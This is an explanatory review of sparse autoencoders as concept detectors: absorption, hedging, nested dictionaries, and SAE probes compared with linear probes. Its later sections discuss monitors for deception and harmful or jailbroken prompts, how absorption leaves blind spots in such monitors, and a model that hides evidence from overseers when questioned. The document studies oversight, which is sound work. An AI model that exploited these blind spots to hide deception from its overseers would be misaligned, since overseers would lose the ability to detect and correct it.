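Concepts can cause trouble for a detector even when their directions are perpendicular, because they rarely occur independently. Some tend to appear together. Others contain one another: every text about tennis is also about sport, and the word "short" always starts with S. In such a pair, the general concept is called the parent and the specific one the child. Training rewards an SAE for exploiting these patterns, which leads to four problems:

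| Problem | Example | Effect on a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Feature splitting | Latents for commas, periods and question marks replace a single latent for punctuation | Each latent has high precision for punctuation but low recall |
| Feature absorption | A latent for words starting with S does not fire on "short" | Recall can be high overall but zero on particular cases |
| Feature hedging | A latent for sport also contains some of the direction for prizes | Activations are too high or too low, causing false alarms and missed cases |
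| Feature composition | A latent for "red triangle" replaces latents for "red" and "triangle" | No single latent detects "red" or "triangle" |

### Why a parent latent stops firing

Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for the word "short". Both have length 1, and they are perpendicular. On most S words the activation vector is p, and on "short" it is p + c. An SAE could rebuild p + c with one latent for each direction, or with a single latent that points along their sum:

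| Latents used on "short" | Active latents | Sum of activations | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for p and one for c | 2 | 2 | p + c |
| One along p + c | 1 | 1.41 | p + c |

The reconstructions are identical, but the combined latent incurs a lower penalty under both L1 and L0. To use it, the SAE has to stop the parent latent from firing on "short", which it can do by changing that latent's encoder row from p to p − c. The dot product is still 1 on other S words, but on "short" it is now (p − c)·(p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0. The parent latent's decoder direction is still p, so inspecting the decoder would not reveal the problem.

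Chanin and colleagues, who named this effect absorption in 2024, proved that even a partial change in this direction reduces the L1 penalty while keeping the reconstruction perfect. Gradient descent can therefore reach full absorption in small steps. (In their proof, the sum of activations falls from 2 to 1 instead of 1.41, because they let the combined decoder direction be longer than 1.) Training a TopK SAE similarly favors absorption, because using one latent instead of two leaves room for another.

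Absorption occurred in a toy model with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. Feature 0 was present on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned all four perfectly. When feature 1 occurred only alongside feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 learned a mixture of the two features' directions. The latent for feature 0 still detected that feature with perfect precision, but its recall was only 80% because it fired on 20% of inputs instead of 25%. The other two latents were unaffected.

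When feature 0 varied in strength, absorption was only partial:

| Magnitude of parent | Magnitude of child | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child latent always adds about 0.78 of the parent's direction, and the parent latent adds whatever is missing. With this partial absorption, ignoring activations below 0.3 as noise would make the parent latent appear inactive whenever the child latent fires. Chanin and colleagues also found weak absorption when the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, so absorption doesn't require perfect containment.

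### The latent that missed "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using the first-letter task described earlier, which compares Gemma Scope latents with linear probes. They prompted Gemma-2-2B with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by an unsolved example with a new word, and took the activation vector at that word. None of the SAEs matched the probes' F1 score.

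In one SAE at layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, a latent for "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most S words but not on "short", although a probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. Instead, a different latent fired that responds to variants of the word, such as "SHORT".

This second latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the second latent fired about five times as strongly as the main one, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. The researchers then ran two ablations to test whether the model used this component, measuring the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters.

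- They set each active latent to zero in turn. Removing the "short" latent reduced the score far more than removing any other.
- They removed only the S direction from the "short" latent's contribution, then repeated the test. Setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect.

The first test alone could not rule out that the model needed the rest of the latent's direction, which represents the word itself, but the second test did. The model was getting the information that "short" starts with S from a latent that would naturally be named "short".

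### Finding splits and measuring absorption

Splitting is easier to find. In an SAE at layer 0, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". If both kinds of word were equally common and each latent detected its own kind perfectly, either latent alone would detect words starting with the letter with a recall of 50% and an F1 of 0.67, while both together would have an F1 of 1. A k-sparse probe therefore improves sharply when k goes from 1 to 2. They counted a split whenever adding one more latent to the probe raised F1 by more than 0.03, and found more splits in sparser SAEs.

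This kind of splitting does little harm to a detector, because the pieces are easy to find and combine. Separate latents for capital and lowercase letters can even be useful. But splitting also means that a bigger dictionary contains fewer new concepts than its size suggests. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that when an SAE doubled in size, only a third of the larger SAE's latents represented new concepts. The rest represented concepts similar to the smaller SAE's, but more sparsely.

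The same test can't find absorption, because a latent for one word adds very little to F1. If 1,000 different words start with S and are equally common, adding the "short" latent raises recall by only 0.1 percentage points. Chanin and colleagues therefore used a separate measure:

1. Use a k-sparse probe to find the main latents for a letter, including any splits.
2. Find the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent.
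3. For each such word, estimate how much each other latent contributes to the model's answer.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the most important latent's decoder direction has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.
5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. A wider SAE has more latents available for specific words, and training for greater sparsity favors using them. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it misses words for which several latents jointly absorb the feature or the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, because by then the model has moved the information about the first letter to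 a later token.

### Must the child lie inside the parent?

The theory predicts that the absorbing latent represents a special case of the parent concept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. Among 31 SAEs that showed absorption on the first-letter task, they counted 7,067 absorbing latents, and none fired only on tokens where the parent latent also fired. This is weak evidence, because a latent counts as absorbing only if it fires on tokens where the parent latent doesn't. Their better evidence is that about half of the tokens on which these latents fire don't start with the relevant letter.

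In one SAE, the latent for "starts with S" missed 682 test tokens that start with S. Other latents had absorbed 486 of these, and one latent alone absorbed 306. It fires on the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including in "stasis" and "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens it fires on start with S. The concepts "starts with S" and "contains st" therefore overlap, but neither contains the other. Where they overlap, the SAE uses the more specific latent. This makes absorption more widespread than the simple derivation implies, because many more pairs of concepts overlap than contain one another.

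Zhang and colleagues also found that absorption explained only 19% of the tokens that a letter's latents missed, although it explained 50–71% in wide TopK SAEs with an L0 of 80 or less. Some of the other SAEs had no latent for the letter, and some words were hard because the model represented their first letter weakly, so low recall alone is not enough to diagnose absorption.

### Red triangles

Composition can happen even when concepts are independent. Suppose every picture contains one triangle, square or circle, coloured red, green or blue. Six latents could represent the colours and shapes separately, with two active on each picture, or nine could represent the combinations, with only one active. If all the directions are perpendicular and the magnitudes are 1, using the combinations again reduces the sum of activations from 2 to 1.41, so the sparsity penalty favours the nine latents.

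If there are three equally common shapes, a "red triangle" latent has perfect precision for "red" but a recall of a third. A detector for red would have to combine three latents, one for each shape. With ten colours and ten shapes, the detector would have to combine ten latents, and the SAE would need 100 latents instead of 20. Composition is therefore a bigger problem for large dictionaries.

Composite latents also have similar decoder directions. "Red triangle" and "red square" have a cosine of 0.5 because they share one of their two components. To look for composition, Bussmann and colleagues take the cosine between each latent and its most similar other latent, then average these cosines. A high average is only indirect evidence of composition, since splitting also produces latents with shared components.

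### Why a small dictionary is not the answer

Absorption and composition get worse as a dictionary grows, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that using a small dictionary causes a different problem.

Suppose an SAE has a single latent and the data has two features, "sport" with direction (1, 0) and "tennis" with direction (0, 1). Sport occurs without tennis on 30% of inputs and with tennis on 10%, and neither occurs on the rest. The latent's activation is the dot product of the input with its direction. Ideally the latent would represent sport and ignore tennis. But the direction with the lowest squared error is a mixture:

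| Direction of latent | Error on other sports | Error on tennis | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| (0.96, 0.29) | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.07 |

Squared error penalizes one large mistake more than several small ones, so hedging, or reconstructing both features imperfectly, lowers the loss. A sparsity penalty hardly discourages hedging here, because the mixed latent fires on exactly the same inputs. The latent still detects sport perfectly, although its activation is 0.96 for other sports and 1.25 for tennis.

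Hedging affects detection more when the features are only correlated. Suppose the second feature is "prizes", which is more common in texts about sport but also occurs elsewhere. If the sport latent contains some of the prize direction, a text about a literary prize will activate it weakly. An L1 penalty discourages these extra activations, and in the toy experiments a strong penalty prevented the mixing. It did not help when the second feature was *less* common alongside the first. The latent then learned a negative component of the second feature, so its activation was too low whenever both were present and could fall below a detection threshold.

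With two latents, the SAE learned both correlated features correctly. Hedging therefore happens only when an SAE has too few latents, but this is probably true of every SAE trained on a language model, since even very large ones seem to miss features.

The group looked for hedging in Gemma-2-2B by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and training it on another 250 million tokens. They also trained a copy without the new latents on the same tokens. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, that part should disappear from the old latent's decoder direction. They therefore measured how much of the difference between the old latents in the two SAEs lay along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the same measurement for random directions.

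This measure was far higher for SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents than for wider ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the widest tested. Some of the measured change may not be hedging, because random directions are a rather weak control. Training probably changes latents mostly along directions that are common in the data. But the theory does predict the steep fall with width, and it also predicts what happened in a case the group examined by hand. When they added a single latent to an SAE, the new latent learned to detect CSS files (which set the style of a web page) in HTML code. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute mainly used to link to such files.

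Hedging and absorption have different causes, and changing the width of the dictionary makes one of them worse:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error |
| Worse when the dictionary is | Wide | Narrow |
| Are both features in the dictionary? | Yes | No, only one |
| What changes | The parent's encoder and the child's decoder | The encoder and decoder of the same latent |

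Correlated features also mix when L0 is too low, as in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments described earlier, so widening the dictionary won't remove every mixture.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, contain several dictionaries of increasing size. The smallest consists of the first m₁ latents, the next of the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. Each has to rebuild the activation vector on its own, and training minimises the sum of their errors:

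loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Here x̂₁ is the reconstruction from the first m₁ latents alone. This penalizes absorption, which wasn't penalized before. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. If the S latent fires on "short", the small dictionary reconstructs p but not c, and the squared error is 1. If absorption stops the S latent from firing, the small dictionary reconstructs neither, and the error is 2.

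Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with five nested dictionaries, from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 40, they compared with BatchTopK SAEs of the same size as follows:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The small loss in reconstruction seems worth accepting for that much less absorption. The average similarity between decoder directions was also much lower, which suggests less composition. Training took about 50% longer. The difference was visible in individual latents in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which now had their own latents.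 A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for both names and one for female names in general that still fired on both.

However, the inner dictionaries are narrow, so they hedge. An inner dictionary with one latent for sport would again do best by mixing some tennis into that latent. *Feature Hedging* proposes balancing the two problems, since absorption adds a negative component of the child to the parent's encoder and hedging adds a positive one. Its balanced version multiplies the loss of each inner dictionary by a weight. A weight of 0 gives an ordinary SAE, which absorbs, and a very large weight gives one that hedges. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 nearly cancelled both effects.

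When the children differed in frequency, no single weight worked for all of them, and even the best choice left some hedging of the most common child and some absorption of the rarest. On Gemma-2-2B, setting each dictionary's weight to about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger dictionary gave better sparse probing and less splitting than an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE. It also kept absorption low. But larger weights did better on a test of removing spurious concepts, which Chanin and colleagues could not explain.

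Low absorption rates can also hide a milder form of the problem. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) studied several kinds of SAE trained on the activations of image encoders. In Matryoshka SAEs, parent latents were more likely to stay active when their children were, but they still tended to be weakly active when the child was strongly active. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, and it resembles the partial absorption in the toy model. Because of it, a parent latent's strength is a poor guide to how strongly the parent concept is present.

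Two other proposals change the training objective without nesting dictionaries. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty that encourages an SAE to use latents consistently across inputs. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts patterns of co-occurring tokens in the training text. Both report less absorption, the second in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B.

### Building the tree into the SAE

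A Matryoshka SAE does not record which latent is the parent of which. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, make this part of the design. Their SAE arranges its latents in layers and assigns each latent in the lower levels of the tree either to a parent or to the root. A latent with a parent can fire only if the parent fires:

activation of child = its usual activation if the parent is active, and 0 otherwise.

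The upper layers must also reconstruct the input without the lower ones, as in a Matryoshka SAE. During training, the method periodically reassigns children that never fire to parents that are often active or reconstruct badly.

The gate alone doesn't guarantee that a child's meaning is related to its parent's. Cao and colleagues describe a latent for times, such as "weekdays" and "morning", whose supposed child fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". The parent was active whenever the child was, but only weakly and for no apparent reason. A latent that fires on 20% of all tokens can also seem to be the parent of almost anything. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's decoder direction to help rebuild the child concept. To test this, they train a linear probe to detect the child latent's activations and check whether the parent's and child's decoder directions are both among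 the five most similar to the probe.

They compared Tree SAEs with Matryoshka, TopK and matching-pursuit SAEs on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 latents and an L0 of roughly 32 to 80. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had similar rates of splitting and absorption, both much lower than TopK's. Tree SAEs did slightly worse than Matryoshka SAEs on composition but reconstructed activations better. Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations best but did worse than TopK on splitting and absorption, so accurate reconstruction was again a poor guide to whether latents match concepts.

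Tree SAEs also had far more parent–child pairs that met both requirements. This result is the least surprising, since Cao and colleagues designed the training to produce such pairs. Some pairs in the learned trees still failed the test, and the SAEs had many dead latents. The gate stops a "short" latent from firing in place of its parent, but it also introduces a new kind of failure, because none of a parent's children can fire on a text that the parent misses.

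Results from Grandien and colleagues also suggest that imposing a tree is not enough. In a different SAE with a built-in hierarchy, parent and child features consistently fired together, but the children were no more specific than their parents.

### Relying on a latent to flag a behaviour

Suppose a company uses a latent for deception to monitor a model's answers. The SAE also has a latent for invented citations, a kind of deception, and that latent has absorbed the deception latent's direction. If invented citations make up 2% of the deceptive answers in the test set, the deception latent could have 98% recall and still miss every one of them. The company would not notice if the model began to invent citations regularly.

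Checking more answers wouldn't help. A detector that missed 20% of deceptive answers at random would have about a one in ten million chance of missing ten in a row, but a detector that always misses invented citations would miss all ten if they were all of that kind. Lowering the threshold may help when absorption is partial, but not when it is complete. In the derivation above, the S latent's encoder gives exactly 0 on "short", the same as on a word with neither feature, so any threshold low enough to catch "short" would also flag unrelated words.

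Blind spots are also hard to notice because researchers usually name a latent by reading the passages on which it fires, and these never include the cases it misses. Chanin and colleagues found the missing word by comparing the latent with a supervised probe, which required labelled examples. Someone monitoring for deception could do the same, and should report recall separately for each known kind of deception. This would not detect failures on kinds of deception that nobody thought to label.

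Adding the absorbing latents to the detector does not easily fix the problem either. Zhang and colleagues found about 79 of them per letter in one SAE with 65,000 latents, and each accounted for only about 1% of the missed tokens. Many also fire on tokens outside the concept. Flagging every token that activates the "st" latent would catch the S words it had absorbed, but 44% of the flagged tokens would be false positives.

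A better approach is to add up the contributions of all the active latents along the parent's direction, p. On "short", the combined latent has activation 1.41 and its direction has a cosine of 0.71 with p, so it contributes 1, the amount the inactive S latent should have contributed. But this sum is the dot product of p with the SAE's reconstruction (leaving out the constant offset). Anyone who knows p well enough to compute the sum could instead take the dot product of p with the original activation vector, without using the SAE.

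## Do learned dictionaries detect concepts better than supervised probes?

Someone with labelled examples of a concept can train a linear probe without an SAE, but an SAE could still help by giving the probe better inputs. An SAE probe is a classifier that takes SAE latents as input, usually a small number of them, instead of the coordinates of the activation vector.

There are good reasons to expect SAE probes to work well. People can read the passages on which each latent fires, so they can see what the probe relies on. The probe also has far fewer inputs than a probe on the residual stream, which has 3,584 coordinates in Gemma-2-9B. With 100 training examples, a linear probe on that many coordinates can perfectly fit almost any labels, even random ones, whereas a probe on 16 latents almost never can. If one latent already matches the concept, a few labeled examples should be enough to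 find it.

The main argument against learned dictionaries is that an SAE computes its latents from the activation vector, so the latents can't contain information that the vector lacks. They probably contain less, because the reconstruction is imperfect. A linear probe on the activations can still do worse, though, because the SAE's encoder is nonlinear. Suppose a concept is present whenever the activation along some direction is above 1 or below −1. No linear probe on the activations can detect it, because the positive examples lie on both sides of the negative ones. But if one latent fires on each side, a linear probe on the latents can detect the concept by adding them.

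### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. The tasks ranged from simple ones, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page.

They took Gemma-2-9B's activation vector at the last token of each text, in layer 20, where ordinary probes worked best, and passed it through a Gemma Scope SAE. They kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative training examples, and fitted a logistic regression to these. In preliminary runs, SAEs with a higher L0 made better probes, while the number of latents in the SAE hardly mattered, so they used the highest L0 available at each of three widths, from 16,000 to 1 million latents.

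Five baseline methods read the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on the vector's main components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Because several SAE probes competed with these, one of them could easily win on the test data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this with a rule they call the "quiver of arrows", in which each method is an arrow that a practitioner could choose:

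1. Train all the baseline methods on a dataset.
2. Choose the one with the highest AUC on validation data.
3. Record the chosen method's AUC on separate test data.
4. Repeat with the SAE probes added to the choices, and compare the two test scores.

For example, suppose logistic regression has an AUC of 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, and an SAE probe has 0.91 and 0.87. Adding the SAE probe to the candidates changes which probe is selected and lowers the test AUC from 0.89 to 0.87. An SAE probe with a validation AUC below 0.90 would not be selected, so the test AUC would stay at 0.89.

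This rule needs validation data that resembles the test data, so when the researchers corrupted the labels or changed the kind of text, they instead compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression.

| Condition | What varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing (up to 1,024 training examples, evenly balanced) | Chosen on 14 of 113 datasets, with a slight fall in average AUC |
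| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful improvement at any size |
| Class imbalance | From 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful improvement at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful improvement at any noise level |
| Covariate shift | Test texts unlike the training texts, on 8 datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

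The result for scarce data is the most surprising, because having fewer inputs should help most when there are few examples. Logistic regression used a penalty on large weights, tuned for each dataset, which was probably enough to prevent overfitting. With very few examples, the rule chose SAE probes on most datasets, but mainly because several methods had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAE probes.

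Including several SAE probes also makes it more likely that one gets a lucky validation score, which could make SAEs look worse than they are. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, and the SAE probes still had a lower average AUC. The researchers repeated every condition except covariate shift on Llama-3.1-8B, using an SAE from the Llama Scope collection. SAE probes again showed no benefit on average, although they clearly outperformed the baselines on a few datasets.

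### The latent that knew only English

To test covariate shift, Kantamneni and colleagues translated some test texts into other languages and replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in other texts. They considered two explanations for the SAE probes' poor results. The probes might rely on irrelevant latents that happened to correlate with the concept in the training data, or the latents might be relevant but stop working on the new texts.

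To test for irrelevant latents, they took the top eight latents for each of three tasks and had a language model describe them. OpenAI's o1 model then ranked the descriptions by relevance, and the researchers removed the least relevant latents. Going from eight latents to one raised AUC on the new texts by 0.024 for detecting the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for a test of logical entailment. (For the third task, identifying politicians, the paper contradicts itself about whether removal helped.)

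These gains were small compared with the losses. The larger problem was that a relevant latent did not generalise. The best latent for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was less active on every translation than on the English phrase, and it didn't fire on the French one at all.

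Its description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", did not indicate that it might miss French. Of the eight latents, the one o1 had ranked last, described as being about scientific experiments, had the highest AUC on French text. Another latent, supposedly for researchers' names, identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.99. Being able to read what a probe relies on is therefore less useful than it seems, at least when all there is to read is short automated descriptions.

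### Reading the whole text

These probes read only the last token, but a concept may appear anywhere in a text. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset after taking each latent's maximum over all tokens. This method, called max-pooling, suits latents because each is zero on most tokens, so its maximum shows whether it fired anywhere. A coordinate of the residual stream depends on many concepts, any of which could have produced its maximum, so max-pooling doesn't suit it.

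Kantamneni and colleagues tried max-pooling on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes beat the last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% without pooling. But the baselines still read only one token. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers added an attention probe, which learns which tokens to read:

score = Σₜ wₜ (v·xₜ), where wₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·xₛ)

Here xₜ is the activation vector at token t. The learned vector v measures the concept, and q determines how much weight each token gets. If a text has three tokens and q·xₜ is 0, 0 and 3, the weights are about 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91, so the probe's output depends almost entirely on the third token.

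Adding attention probes to the baselines reduced the SAE win rate to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent advantage had come from reading more tokens. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes this as a repeated pattern in the project, in which SAEs looked promising until the group searched seriously for a baseline and the improvement disappeared.

### Harmful requests in disguise

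Google DeepMind's interpretability team had worked extensively on SAEs and wanted to know whether they helped with a practical task. The team tested them on detecting harmful user requests to Gemma 2 9B, regardless of how the model replied. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025 in a post titled *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*.

The team trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, and some of the harmless ones only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training data. They expected SAE probes to do better on these because sparse probes should pick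 up fewer accidental patterns.

A linear probe generalized to new kinds of prompt better than probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents did. The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones. Probes on a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. SAE probes with about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

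Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions to see whether the SAE had discarded relevant information. AUC fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones. On the new prompts, the chance of ranking a random harmless prompt above a random harmful one rose from about 0.1% to about 5%.

The linear probe also had some help from the SAE. In an early version of the data, one of the best latents seemed to detect question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and similar clues before the final tests. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have learned them too and generalised less well.

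Partly because of these results, the team stopped giving priority to fundamental research on SAEs. Sam Marks, who had earlier used SAEs to remove a gender bias from a classifier, replied that the experiment was not a good test of them, because even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not produce sparse probes that generalise better. Marks thought the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and that a fairer test would have people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a probe may use.

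This is a reasonable objection to using the result to judge how well SAEs represent a model's concepts, but it matters less to someone who just wants a detector. One of the post's authors replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes work and SAEs don't. Kantamneni and colleagues also ran pruning experiments close to the test Marks wanted, with a language model in place of a person, and the gains were small.

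### Asking the model a question first

An SAE can only rearrange information that is already in an activation vector, but making the model do more computation can change the vector itself. Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested this approach on a version of GPT-4o at OpenAI in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. Their prompted probe adds a question after the passage, such as whether the passage contains violence, and reads the activation at the last token, where the model must gather the information relevant to answering.

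They compared this with three alternatives:

- an ordinary probe on the passage's last token;
- a probe on 1,000 max-pooled latents from an SAE with about 512,000 latents;
- the model's own answer, measured by how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No".

The tasks were to detect harassment, violence, false answers to obscure factual questions, and positive film reviews. Which method was best depended on the conditions:

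| Condition | Finding |
|---|---|
| Few labels | Prompted probes generally did best |
| Many labels | Prompted and SAE probes were about equally good, and both could beat the model's own answer |
| Many labels but no computing time for an extra prompt | SAE probes beat ordinary probes |
| Film reviews with few labels | SAE probes did worse than last-token probes |
| Test texts unlike the training texts | Prompted probes matched or beat ordinary ones in all four comparisons, while SAE probes were worse in two |

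The film reviews were probably an exception because the model had already summarised the sentiment at the last token, so pooling over the other tokens mostly added noise. Combining prompts with SAE latents did not improve results much further. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the two methods do a similar job, because both collect information scattered over the passage.

If so, some of the SAE probes' advantage over ordinary probes may again come from reading more tokens. The study did not include attention probes, a significant omission given how much they changed Kantamneni and colleagues' results. Its favourable findings for SAEs are therefore better evidence that pooling helps than that SAE latents do.

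An extra prompt makes monitoring slower and more expensive, but less so if the question comes after the passage, because the model can then process the passage once and answer many questions about it. Tillman and Mossing also warn that if a model had learned to deceive its overseers, the question might lead it to hide what they were looking for. A probe that adds nothing to the text could not trigger this.

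### A personal-data detector in production

The best evidence for SAE probes comes from a commercial product. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector for personal data in messages to AI agents run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. The detector labels each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or none of these. It uses the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the main model only for this purpose.

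For privacy reasons, Goodfire had to train on artificial messages, but the detector had to work on real ones, which were more varied in format and length. Goodfire tested several kinds of classifier and kept the best for each type of input: a random forest for SAE latents and boosted decision trees for raw activations. It also tried attention probes on both. The random forest on SAE latents, which Rakuten deployed, had better recall than any of the alternatives, and its recall fell considerably less between artificial and real messages.

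Kantamneni and Smith found the opposite, and Goodfire offers several possible reasons for the difference. The change from artificial to real data may have been larger than in earlier tests. The task was to classify single tokens, not whole texts. The SAE had only 32,768 latents, eight for each dimension of the stream, so it may have had less feature splitting. Many of the messages were also in Japanese, and in separate tests on artificial data, SAE probes beat activation probes on Japanese and mixed-language text but not on English-only text.

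The last reason is consistent with the "living room" result, because Goodfire trained its SAE on both English and Japanese text, so the latents could learn patterns from both languages. How well an SAE probe generalises may depend heavily on whether the SAE's training data covered the new kind of text. That would also explain why additional training on chat conversations helped in DeepMind's test, though neither study tested the idea directly.

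Goodfire also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a considerably smaller language model, on the same artificial data. DeBERTa matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each piece of personal data, and did better when detectors only had to find at least half of the tokens in each piece. The main advantage of probes is that once the Llama model is running, adding another detector takes almost no extra computation.

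Probing Llama also worked much better than prompting it. The SAE probe had an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire asked the same model to find the personal data. Large models that performed about as well as the probe when prompted cost 10 to 500 times as much to run. But most of these savings would also apply to a probe on raw activations, so they support probing in general rather than SAE probes specifically.

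One 2026 result also slightly favours learned dictionaries: the small lead over raw probes that Barin-Pacela and colleagues found with per-sample sparse coding.

### Could better training close the gap?

If SAE probes lose because of a flaw in how researchers train SAEs, correcting it might reverse the results. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examines one possible flaw. At certain tokens, a few coordinates of the residual stream take enormous values. As a result, a single direction, the first principal component, can account for most of the variation in the activation vectors. In the middle layers of the ten models studied, it accounts for 70% to 99.9%.

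Minimising squared error gives the dominant direction a lot of weight in an SAE's training, even if that direction has little to do with the concepts a person wants to detect. On tokens with massive activations, TopK SAEs in three of the models used about 63 of their 64 active latents to reconstruct it. Explained variance, the usual measure of reconstruction, also hides how poorly an SAE reconstructs the other directions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but left a third of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

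The proposed fix has three steps:

1. Find the dominant direction and subtract each activation vector's component along it.
2. Train the SAE on what remains.
3. Add the subtracted component back to the SAE's reconstruction before passing it to the model.

The fix reduced the error outside the dominant direction in every model tested, by 0.8% to 33.9%, but it hardly affected detection. When Delisle and Tan trained probes on 20 latents for four tasks covering sentiment, news topics and emotions, the fix changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. Results on individual tasks ranged from 2.4 points worse to 3.1 points better.

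A likely reason is that a probe selects its latents using labels. Latents that mostly reconstruct the dominant direction made up only about 1% of the dictionary, and they are unlikely to vary much with a concept such as sentiment, so the probe can leave them out. The flaw matters more when researchers choose latents by how much removing them worsens the model's predictions, because these latents then rank near the top.

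It also can't explain much of the negative evidence from 2025, because Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the SAE collections that Kantamneni and colleagues used, were barely affected. In these SAEs, the error outside the dominant direction was typically only 2–5% larger than the reported total error, whereas in an unfiltered collection for Qwen models it was almost 100 times as large.

Newer designs that reduce absorption might still help. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, from the original ReLU SAE to the Matryoshka SAE. Newer designs made slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. The improvement with the best evidence so far is training on more relevant data, which closed about half of the gap in DeepMind's test.

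### Known concepts and unknown ones

A linear probe on the raw activations is the best place to start when the concept is known and labelled examples are available. It takes little compute, and SAE latents did not improve on it in most of these comparisons. An attention probe is worth trying if the evidence is spread over a long text. With few labels, a prompted probe is usually better if there is computing time to spare, and with no labels, one can ask the model directly. An SAE probe is worth considering if a suitable SAE already exists and the real data will differ from the training data, as at Rakuten. But the evidence that SAE probes handle this difference better is mixed, so an SAE probe should first have to beat the simpler probes on realistic examples.

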